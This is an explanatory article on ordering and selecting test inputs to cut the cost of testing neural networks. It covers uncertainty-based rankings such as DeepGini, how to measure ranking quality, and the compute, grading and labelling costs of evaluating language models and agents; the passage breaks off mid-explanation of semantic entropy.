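# Prioritising test inputs to reduce the cost of testing neural networks

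## What prioritising test inputs means and what it can save

Test input prioritisation means ordering a neural network's test inputs by usefulness, so that a tester who runs out of time or money has already dealt with the most important ones. A related practice, test input selection, uses only a small subset of the inputs. Software engineers developed both ideas for ordinary programs. From 2019 on, researchers adapted them to neural networks, first to image classifiers and later to language models and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software.

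Prioritising test inputs is meant to save time and money. Testing a network requires running it on many inputs and comparing its answers with correct ones. Either step can be slow or expensive, and methods differ in which step they save on.

### Classifiers, labels and failures

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for instance an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. The network consists of layers of small computing units joined by weighted connections, and a training process sets the weights from a large collection of examples with known answers. For each new input the last layer produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, write it, a class $j$ with raw score $z_j$ gets the probability

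$$\sigma(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If a photograph gets raw scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the softmax output is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted class is cat. Every forward pass, meaning one run of the network on one input, yields these numbers at no extra charge. They look like chances of being right, but they can be badly off: Byun and colleagues mention doctored images that a person sees as an ostrich and a network classes as a panda with 99% confidence.

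A label is the correct answer for an input, and a test set is a collection of inputs kept out of training and used to check the finished network. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test inputs it gets right, and a failure is a test input it gets wrong. Some networks predict a number instead of a class. Byun and colleagues tested one that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line of the runway. Such an estimate is never exactly right, so a failure is an error larger than a chosen threshold. For a language model or an agent, a failure is usually a wrong final answer or an unfinished task. The difference matters because many of the older methods need a list of classes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, concede that their method does not carry over directly to systems that generate text, where there is no predicted class.

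Terminology in the field is inconsistent. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, found 14 names for the task of finding wrongly predicted inputs. Software-testing papers often call such an input a fault. *DeepGD* (2023) instead uses "fault" to mean the root cause of a failure, and argues that counting failures can mislead because many of them may share one cause. For example, if a model misread fifty street scenes because of fog, there would be fifty failures but perhaps only one fault.

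### From regression tests to bought labels

When programmers change software, they rerun its old tests to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. The collection of tests tends to grow with the program until running all of it becomes impractical. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) surveys the remedies. Testers can remove redundant tests, rerun only the tests that touch the changed code, or keep every test and run the most promising first. Ordering the tests is suitable when all of them might run but testing may be stopped at any moment.

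In ordinary regression testing, the expected result of an old test is normally on file, and the expense lies in running it. With neural networks, inputs are plentiful and running a small image classifier on them takes very little time, but people have to supply the correct answers. A camera on a car, for example, collects more images in a day than anyone will ever look at. Byun and colleagues point out that the need for people is almost inherent, since a program that could supply the right answers automatically would make the network unnecessary. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, trace the same point to Davis and Weyuker, who made it about conventional programs written to find answers that nobody yet knew.

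Labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of images in more than 20,000 categories, took over 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). Several annotators usually have to check each other's labels, as Li and colleagues note, and in fields such as medical diagnosis they must be specialists.

### What counts as a good order

Rothermel and colleagues gave prioritisation its formal definition for ordinary software, and the neural-network papers have taken it over nearly unchanged. Let $T$ be a test set, $PT$ the set of all possible orderings of $T$, and $f$ a function that gives every ordering a score. The task is to find an ordering $T'$ in $PT$ such that

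$$f(T') \ge f(T'') \quad \text{for every } T'' \in PT.$$

Solving this directly is difficult for two reasons. The number of orderings grows quickly, and ten inputs already have 3,628,800. More seriously, if $f$ rewards finding failures early, computing it requires knowing which inputs fail, which takes the labels the tester hopes to avoid collecting. Practical methods therefore give each input a score as a guess at how likely it is to fail, and sort by that score. DeepGini, for example, puts first the inputs whose softmax output is spread most evenly over the classes.

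Researchers can still measure afterwards how good the order was, on test sets that already have all their labels. Their usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For $n$ test inputs of which $k$ are failures, with the $i$-th failure at position $o_i$ in the ranking,

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

If a list of 10 test inputs has failures at positions 1 and 3, the positions add up to 4 and $kn$ is 20, so APFD is 1 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.85. More intuitively, APFD is the average share of the list still to come when the tester reaches each failure, counting half of the failure's own place. That share is 9.5 out of 10 for the failure at position 1 and 7.5 out of 10 for the failure at position 3, and the average of 0.95 and 0.75 is 0.85. APFD is also the area under a curve that plots the share of failures found against the share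 of the list worked through.

The best possible order in this example has the two failures at positions 1 and 2 and scores 0.90. The worst has them at positions 9 and 10 and scores 0.10. Random orders average 0.50. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 because the failures themselves take up places. The maximum is $1 - k/(2n)$, so it drops as the model fails on a larger share of inputs. Feng and colleagues rescale the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1, which would give the example (0.85 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.94. A reader comparing APFD figures from two papers needs to know whether each paper rescaled its scores and what share of inputs the model failed on. Byun and colleagues report scores of 74.9% to 94.8% for their first rankings, well above the 50% average for random orders.

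### Ordering everything or choosing a few

Selection picks a subset of a size fixed in advance and discards the other inputs. In regression testing, the word usually means picking the tests relevant to a code change, but in work on neural networks it means any choice of a subset under a budget, which is a limit on the number of inputs, labels or runs. Li and colleagues prefer prioritisation because a ranking can be turned into a selection by taking the top inputs, and because an input left out of a selection may never be tested.

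The top of a ranking is not always the best set of tests to run. Yoo and Harman reproduce a small example from the software engineers Tallam and Gupta, in which a program has six requirements to check. One test covers three of them, while three other tests cover two each and together cover all six. A tester who can run only one test should choose the one that covers three, but a tester who can run three should choose the other three. No single ordering suits both testers, because a ranking has to be reasonable wherever the tester stops, while a selection only has to be good at one size. The same problem arises with images when those at the top of a ranking are near-copies of one another.

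### Finding failures and estimating the score

Testers use a small test for two purposes. One is to find inputs on which the model fails, so that they can study the failures and repair the model, often by training it further on those inputs. The other is to estimate the model's score on the full test set or its accuracy in use. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, connect these purposes to an older distinction between debug testing, which is meant to expose failures, and operational testing, which is meant to estimate reliability in actual use.

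Hu and colleagues define two very different goals. Finding failures means choosing the subset of test inputs on which the model does worst, while estimating performance means choosing the subset on which its score is closest to its score on all the inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 10,000 images correctly and fails on the other 500. A random sample of 100 images will contain about five failures. The accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of the accuracy on all 10,000, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 100), and halving that error takes four times as many labels. But about 95 of the 100 labels only confirm that the model was right, and the tester can learn little about the other 495 failures from five examples. Now suppose a ranking puts 60 failures in its first 100 places. The tester has twelve times as many failures to learn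 from, but the model's accuracy on those 100 images is only 40%, so it can't be used directly as an estimate of overall accuracy.

A tester who knows how likely each input was to enter the sample can weight the results to correct for uneven chances of selection. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) uses this approach and aims to combine a small test set, a trustworthy estimate and many exposed failures. A plain ranking can't be corrected this way, because inputs below the cutoff have no chance of being selected.

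### What a test costs

The effort of testing a neural network goes into getting the labels, running the model under test, and computing the ranking or the sample. The table compares four ways of testing when there are $N$ inputs and the tester wants to label only $n$ of them. A surrogate here is a model that stands in for the one under test and takes less compute to run.

| Way of testing | Runs of the model under test | Labels | Extra computation |
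|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | $N$ | $N$ | none |
| Random sample | $n$ | $n$ | almost none |
| Ranking by the model's own outputs | $N$ | $n$ | scoring and sorting $N$ outputs |
| Choice guided by a surrogate | $n$ | $n$ | at least $N$ runs of the surrogate |

The third row describes DeepGini and most of the well-known methods for classifiers. These methods save labels but no model runs, because they need the model's output for every input before they can rank any. Feng and colleagues concede this but argue that the running time is "completely negligible" compared with the cost of labelling by hand.

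For the networks tested, ranking the inputs took far less time than labelling them would. The largest network had 7,242 neurons, and the standard test sets held between 10,000 and about 26,000 small images. Ranking 10,000 images of digits took 0.45 seconds, while a person who needed five seconds per image would spend about 14 hours labelling them.

The argument depends on running an input costing much less than labelling it, and on the labels not existing yet. Either condition can fail. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, reports an average cost per task of between $0.0175 and $1.1545, depending on the model and the software around it. At those prices, running a pool of 1,000 tasks costs from $17.50 to $1,154.50 before any ranking by outputs can start. A dollar per task is small compared with the cost of an hour of a specialist's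 time, but it is nearly the whole cost if an automatic check supplies the label. Many benchmarks for language models already include the answers, so a method that begins by running every input saves nothing on them, because the full score is known once the runs finish.

Repeated testing also makes running the model a larger share of the expense, because a photograph's label can be reused for every later version of the model, while each version needs its own runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, stress that developers evaluate language models repeatedly, during training, between releases and after deployment, and that the computation spent on each input is growing. Their method belongs in the fourth row of the table. A smaller model answers every question ten times, the spread of its answers guides the sampling,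 and the large model needs to answer only the sampled questions. The method cut the labelling budget by 22.9% on average compared with random sampling at the same precision, which is a useful but modest saving.

The time spent on ranking is easy to overlook, and it varies more than either of the other costs. Li and colleagues timed more than twenty methods on test sets of 5,000 to 70,000 inputs. Methods that do simple arithmetic on softmax outputs took between 0.01 and 0.07 seconds, not counting the time to compute those outputs. Their own method, which compares each input with the training data, took from 11 seconds to 19 minutes. One older method that tracks activity inside the network needed more than 100 hours on a set of 26,032 images of house numbers, which a person could have labelled in about 36 hours at five seconds an image. That method rescores all the remaining inputs after every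 pick, so doubling the test set roughly quadruples the work.

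## Why testing costs more as models and test sets grow

Labelling is the main expense in testing a small image classifier, but running a large language model through a test set just once can cost thousands of dollars, and its answers are often harder to check.

### A formula for the cost

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable weights that training sets. For each token, a forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a test has $N$ inputs, each input takes $T$ tokens on average (counting what the model reads and what it writes), the model has $P$ parameters, and the tester runs every input $R$ times. The number of operations is then about

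$$C = N \times T \times 2P \times R.$$

Grading and labelling come on top:

$$\text{cost} = c\,C + g\,N R + \ell\,N,$$

where $c$ is the price of one operation, $g$ the price of grading one answer and $\ell$ the price of one label. Every run needs its own grading, while labels can be reused.

Running 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each once through a model with 70 billion parameters means processing 10 million tokens at 140 billion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in total. This takes 3,500 seconds of chip time, just under an hour, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. Doubling the number of questions $N$, the tokens per question, the number of runs $R$ or the number of parameters doubles the computation, and doubling all four multiplies it by 16. Doubling $N$ or $R$ also doubles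 the grading, but only $N$ affects the number of labels.

### Longer answers and longer tasks

Tokens per input range from a few hundred for a short question to tens of millions for a long task. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, use far more tokens than older models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits per question from published evaluations: 16,000 tokens for HealthBench (medical conversations), 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines) and a million for FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). At 64,000 tokens per question, the example above would take 62 hours of chip time instead of one.

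Agents use more tokens because they work in steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and the model normally rereads the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 10,000 at the tenth, for a total of 55,000. Twenty steps take 210,000 tokens, nearly four times as many for twice the steps. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, token use often grew by a larger proportion than the limit on an agent's messages when that limit went from 15 to 30 and then to 50.

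Harder tasks need more steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the tokens that agents needed with the time that skilled people take on 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These are rough orders of magnitude, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

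Caps on steps, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable, as AISI notes, but they can change the result. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's shorter hacking exercises only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

Extra tokens do not always improve results. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But the models they tested date from 2025, and AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets. A low token cap is therefore most likely to give misleading results when a strong new model attempts long tasks, which is also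 when a cap saves the most money.

### Where the formula misleads

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters that activates 40 billion per token needs about 80 billion operations per token, not 1.2 trillion, so $P$ should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows with text length.

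Caching matters more for agents. A provider can store the results of processing the history, reuse them at the next step, and charge less for those tokens. In the twenty-step example, perfect caching would leave 20,000 new tokens to process out of 210,000. Actual savings vary. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, reports that models with a working cache drew between 36% and 92% of their input from it.

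Prices follow the number of operations only loosely. Providers charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices also fall. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after its release. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap models are of limited help to testers, because anyone who has to measure the newest model must pay its price.

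### Why a test needs many inputs

The other way to save is to use fewer inputs, which makes the score less precise. Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of passing a test drawn at random. The result of one test, counted as 1 or 0, has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of that:

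$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model at 80% accuracy, 1,000 tests give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.5 points takes 6,400 tests. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

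Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. If two models, each about 80% accurate, answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 1.8 points, so a real gap of 2 points could easily disappear or look twice as large. Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores.

Running each question several times is only a partial substitute for adding questions. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, and the tester runs each of $n$ randomly drawn questions $R$ times, then

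$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{R}\right].$$

The first term comes from differences between questions, and the second from the model's inconsistency on a single question. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second term is zero and extra runs add no precision. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, running each question five times would give the same precision as running five times as many questions once. Most models fall between these two cases.

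Long runs and large test sets are hard to combine. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, and they used at most 100 tasks from any benchmark and only 12 from FrontierMath. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark precisely, since at a 50% success rate with one attempt per task, the standard error is 14 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues needed less precision because they compared token budgets on the same tasks, and they made five attempts at each.

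### How one test becomes thousands

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a researcher who would ideally test every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on dozens of benchmarks. After training, the researcher may want to vary the prompt's format, the number of worked examples in it and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

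A team that tests 20 checkpoints on 12 benchmarks with 3 prompt formats and 5 random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's random choices) runs 3,600 tests. If each test is the size of the 70-billion-parameter example, together they take 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and 3,500 hours of chip time. At $2.50 per hour, the total is $8,750, although each test costs less than $3. Few teams would run every combination, but even a modest design grows quickly. McFadyen and colleagues ran 398 tasks with six models, two kinds of feedback and five attempts per combination, for a total of 23,880 attempts.

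The hourly price comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of evaluation costs by the EvalEval Coalition, which works on shared standards for evaluation data. It gives Pythia, a family of 16 small language models, as an extreme case of repeated testing. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each model, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues observed that testing so many checkpoints can cost more than training the models.

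### What evaluations have cost

In 2022 Stanford researchers released HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios, mostly questions with short answers. According to EvalEval, testing one commercial model on it cost between $85 and $10,926, and testing 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total. Tests of this kind can now be very cheap. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 504 question-answering runs cost $129.90, or about 26 cents each.

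Testing agents costs more per task. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. A rollout is one agent's complete attempt at one task. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total and averaged $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each. The average cost of running one agent on a benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench (data-analysis tasks) to over $450 for Online Mind2Web (website tasks). The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

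The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and controls when the model is called again. On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42.3%, while the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and solved 40.0%. If the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of this 2.3-point gap is about 4 points, so the test can't establish which agent is better.

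Mistakes can waste a whole set of runs. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of one group of tests they had already paid for, after an inspection of the logs showed that a scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

The EvalEval accounting combines HAL's figures with estimates for other benchmarks. The ranges in the table reflect different models, scaffolds and token budgets.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
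|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 reported software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | one type of model trained on 16 scientific datasets | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

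Each test in The Well, a benchmark for networks that simulate physical and biological systems, includes training a network, so the formula does not apply. The tester trains the design on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates (settings for how fast the weights change), and each run takes 12 hours on one H100. One design therefore takes 80 runs, or 960 GPU-hours, and comparing four designs takes 3,840 GPU-hours.

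PaperBench shows how expensive grading can become. An agent's attempts at the 20 papers cost about $8,000, and a small language model can grade them for $1,320. Grading with a stronger model would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, twice as much as the attempts. Liu and colleagues point out that tasks in niche subjects without an established benchmark often need a human specialist to grade them. In those cases, $g$ may be the largest term in the formula.

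Most of these prices cover a single run. Running everything in Princeton University's *HAL* eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The HAL website listed 26,597 rollouts by November 2026, but it has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. Shortening benchmarks saves less for agents than for plain questions, with published savings of 2 to 3.5 times for agents compared with 100 to 200 times for HELM.

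Figures from the second half of 2026 are in the same range or higher. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, at several hundred dollars, and that of one pass through its counterpart with images at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Running OSWorld, a benchmark on which agents operate a computer, costs up to thousands of dollars per model, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why its developers settled for one run.

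In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make language models run faster. Twelve two-hour runs cost between $70 and $1,650 depending on the agent's model, while the chips for the experiments cost about $48. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports average costs per research task from $3.90 to $89.90. The most expensive model scored 0.790, while one that cost $16.50 per task scored 0.772.

A single difficult task can still be cheap to attempt. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In the formula, $N$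 was 1 and $R$ was 12. Repeated attempts measure how reliably the model breaks into that one network, but AISI would have to build and run more networks to estimate its success on others.

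## Ranking tests by how unsure the model is of its answer

The rankings that need the least computation sort test inputs by the softmax output alone. They put first the inputs where no class scores clearly above the others, because classifiers tend to get more of those wrong. These rankings reduce the number of inputs that need labels, but the model must still run on every input.

In 2019 Byun and colleagues compared confidence, uncertainty and surprise as signals for ranking test inputs. Confidence comes from a single softmax output. Uncertainty is how much the outputs vary when the same input is run many times with small random changes to the network. Surprise is the distance between the network's internal activity on an input and its activity on the training examples.

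Byun and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used three signals to rank images from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. They scored each ranking as a percentage of what a perfect order would get. The three signals did about equally well. For the most accurate network, which got 95.7% of the images right, confidence scored 94.8, uncertainty 93.6 and surprise 94.3, compared with about 51 for a random order. For the least accurate, which got 72.9% right, the scores were 87.9, 88.0 and 88.1, compared with about 58 for a random order. Confidence needed one run per image, while uncertainty needed 100. Confidence also needed no comparison with the training data.

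### Four ways to score a softmax output

Suppose a classifier gives an input the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, of which $p_{(1)}$ is the largest and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Four scores are in common use. Each is defined here so that a higher score means a less certain answer, as in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022).

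- DeepGini: $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$
- Maximum probability: $1 - p_{(1)}$
- Margin: $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$
- Entropy: $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$

The DeepGini score is the chance that two classes drawn independently according to the softmax output will differ. That chance is 0.5 for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1). Byun and colleagues used entropy for their confidence ranking. Uncertainty as measured by DeepGini, maximum probability or entropy is highest only when all classes have equal probability, while uncertainty as measured by margin is highest whenever the top two classes tie.

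Feng and colleagues illustrate DeepGini with four tests and three classes. The table adds the other scores, with natural logarithms for entropy.

| Test | Softmax output | DeepGini | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
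| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

Every column gives the order D, A, C, B.

With only two classes, the four scores always rank tests in the same order. If the larger probability is $p$, the other is $1-p$, and the scores become $2p(1-p)$ for DeepGini, $1-p$ for maximum probability, $2(1-p)$ for margin and $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ for entropy. Each of these falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so sorting by any of them is the same as sorting by $p$. When Weiss and Tonella tested a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all four scores had the same APFD, 73.52%.

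With three classes, these measures can rank tests differently. For example, a model might output (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one test and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for another. Maximum probability is 0.5 for both, so it doesn't separate them. Margin ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0) first, with a score of 1 against 0.75, because its top two classes are equally likely. DeepGini ranks (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) first, with a score of 0.625 against 0.5, because the probability is spread over more classes. Entropy gives the same order as DeepGini, with scores of 1.04 and 0.69.

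DeepGini and entropy can also rank outputs differently, although Feng and colleagues call them almost equivalent. An output of (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) has a DeepGini score of 0.49, just below the 0.50 of (0.5, 0.5, 0), but its entropy is 0.85, well above the other output's 0.69. This is because the logarithm gives small probabilities more weight than squaring does. Feng and colleagues preferred squares because they are simpler to compute.

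Such cases seem to matter little in practice. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and the plain maximum probability. A likely reason is that modern classifiers usually put nearly all the probability on two classes, so their outputs are close to the two-class case. Li and colleagues assume this concentration on two classes in their method.

### The original DeepGini experiment

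Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They used two networks for each dataset, making eight pairs. They give detailed results for one pair, MNIST with the 258-neuron network LeNet-5, and report similar trends for the others.

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, DeepGini reached a normalised APFD of 0.984 in 0.45 seconds. Coverage methods, which rank tests by the activity they cause inside the network, reached at most 0.66, and one took more than nine hours. A score of 0.984 means that failures ranked, on average, no more than 160 places lower than they would in a perfect order. At 0.66, the average gap is roughly 3,400 places.

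This was strong evidence against the coverage methods of the time, but it did not show that DeepGini's formula was better than other uncertainty scores, because Feng and colleagues did not compare it with entropy or maximum probability. The experiment also favoured DeepGini by using adversarial images, which an attacker's program alters slightly to make the network fail. Weiss and Tonella point out that such an attack typically makes the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which leaves other classes with a fairly high probability. Any score based on the softmax output will easily pick out such images.

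Feng and colleagues tested retraining using only adversarial images. They added the top-ranked 10% to the training data and measured accuracy on other adversarial images. Accuracy averaged 96% with the images DeepGini chose and 83% to 85% with those the coverage methods chose, but they did not test a random choice. Byun and colleagues did, retraining each network with 600 extra images of digits. Choosing images by confidence worked better than choosing at random for their two most accurate networks and worse for the other two, though they retrained too few times to rule out chance.

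### Confident errors

All four scores rank an input near the bottom if the model gives one class almost all the probability, whether or not the answer is right. For example, class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a DeepGini score of about 0.02. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (Bao, Sha and colleagues, 2023) shows a CIFAR-10 network classing a horse as a bird and a truck as a cat, each with 99% probability. The same network recognised an aeroplane correctly with a probability of only 32%. A tester working down the ranking would label the aeroplane early and might never reach the horse or the truck.

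A network can overstate its confidence and still rank test inputs usefully. If it were right 90% of the time when its softmax output was 99%, and 60% of the time when the output was 80%, sorting from lowest output to highest would still put the riskier inputs first. The ranking is less useful when wrong answers have outputs similar to those of correct answers.

Li and colleagues trace many of these failures to inputs unlike the training data. They illustrate this with points in a plane that form two crescents, one for each class. A score based on competition between the classes is high near the boundary between them and low everywhere else, including regions far from both crescents where the network had no training examples. The network can confidently misclassify a distorted or unusual image that falls in such a region.

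### Attempts to catch confident errors

Bao and colleagues' remedy, nearest neighbour smoothing (NNS), mixes an input's softmax output with those of similar inputs:

$$\hat p(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + \frac{1-\alpha}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} p(x')$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ test inputs most similar to $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the input's own output. The experiments used $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the network gives the horse image 0.99 for bird and 0.01 for horse, but gives each of its ten neighbours 0.01 for bird and 0.99 for horse, the smoothed output is 0.5 for each class. This raises the image's DeepGini score from 0.02 to 0.5 and moves it close to the top of the ranking. Smoothing needs no labels, but it needs a list of numbers describing each image, taken from either the tested network or a separate one. It also needs the distance between every pair of images, which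 is about 50 million distances for 10,000 images.

Using descriptions from the tested network, NNS raised DeepGini's APFD by 0.4 to 5 points for 14 of 15 networks on clean images. Descriptions from a separate network helped more on STL-10, a set of larger photographs on which the tested networks were only about 54% accurate, but lowered the scores on distorted images of clothing. The method depends on good neighbours, because averaging the network's outputs does not reveal a confident mistake that it repeats across a whole group of similar images.

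In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead switch off some of the network's features, meaning the outputs of individual units in a late layer. For each class, they take training examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, switch off one feature at a time, and record how far the average probability of the correct class drops. They then list the features that make the least difference for that class. To rank a test input, the method finds the predicted class, sets the features on its list to zero, reruns only the layers that follow, and computes DeepGini from the new output. This works if confident errors rely on features that correct answers hardly use, a pattern Chen and colleagues found in measurements on two networks.

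Monte Carlo dropout is the usual way to measure what Byun and colleagues call uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Testers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network. Disagreement between runs on the same input suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. The method also works for networks without a softmax output. For two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position, Byun and colleagues ranked images by the variance of the estimates. This ranking scored 86.2 and 77.6 with 100 runs per image, compared with 82.8 and 74.9 with ten.

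This method needs many forward passes for every input. At the 200 runs that Weiss and Tonella used, 10,000 images take two million passes, and ranking an MNIST test set took 221 seconds instead of about one. The extra runs raised the APFD from 87.8% to 90.6% on a test set that included distorted digits, but on film reviews it fell from 73.5% to 60.4%.

Chen and colleagues compared the three repairs on eight image classifiers, with DeepGini as the score in each case. The table gives averages.

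| Method | Runs per input | Seconds per 10,000 inputs | APFD, clean images | APFD, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini alone | 1 | under 5 | 82.95% | 71.18% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 | 1,144 | 82.32% | 71.22% |
| NNS | 1 | 368 | 83.87% | 72.39% |
| FAST | 1, plus the last layers again | 122 | 85.43% | 73.61% |

Most of FAST's 122 seconds goes into building the lists of features, which a tester does once per network. Its gain of 2.5 points on clean images did not recur in the comparison by Li and colleagues, who include FAST's first author, Jialuo Chen. There, FAST scored below plain DeepGini on all six clean test sets, and NNS scored below it on five. NNS helped on all four sets that included adversarial images.

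### Uncertainty about written answers

A language model's softmax output at each step covers every token that could come next, rather than a fixed list of answers. A tester could average the entropy of these outputs over a whole answer, but the result would mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Modern language models are also systematically overconfident, as Liu and colleagues note, so their token-level entropy falls in a narrow range of low values.

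Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy as a solution in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups:

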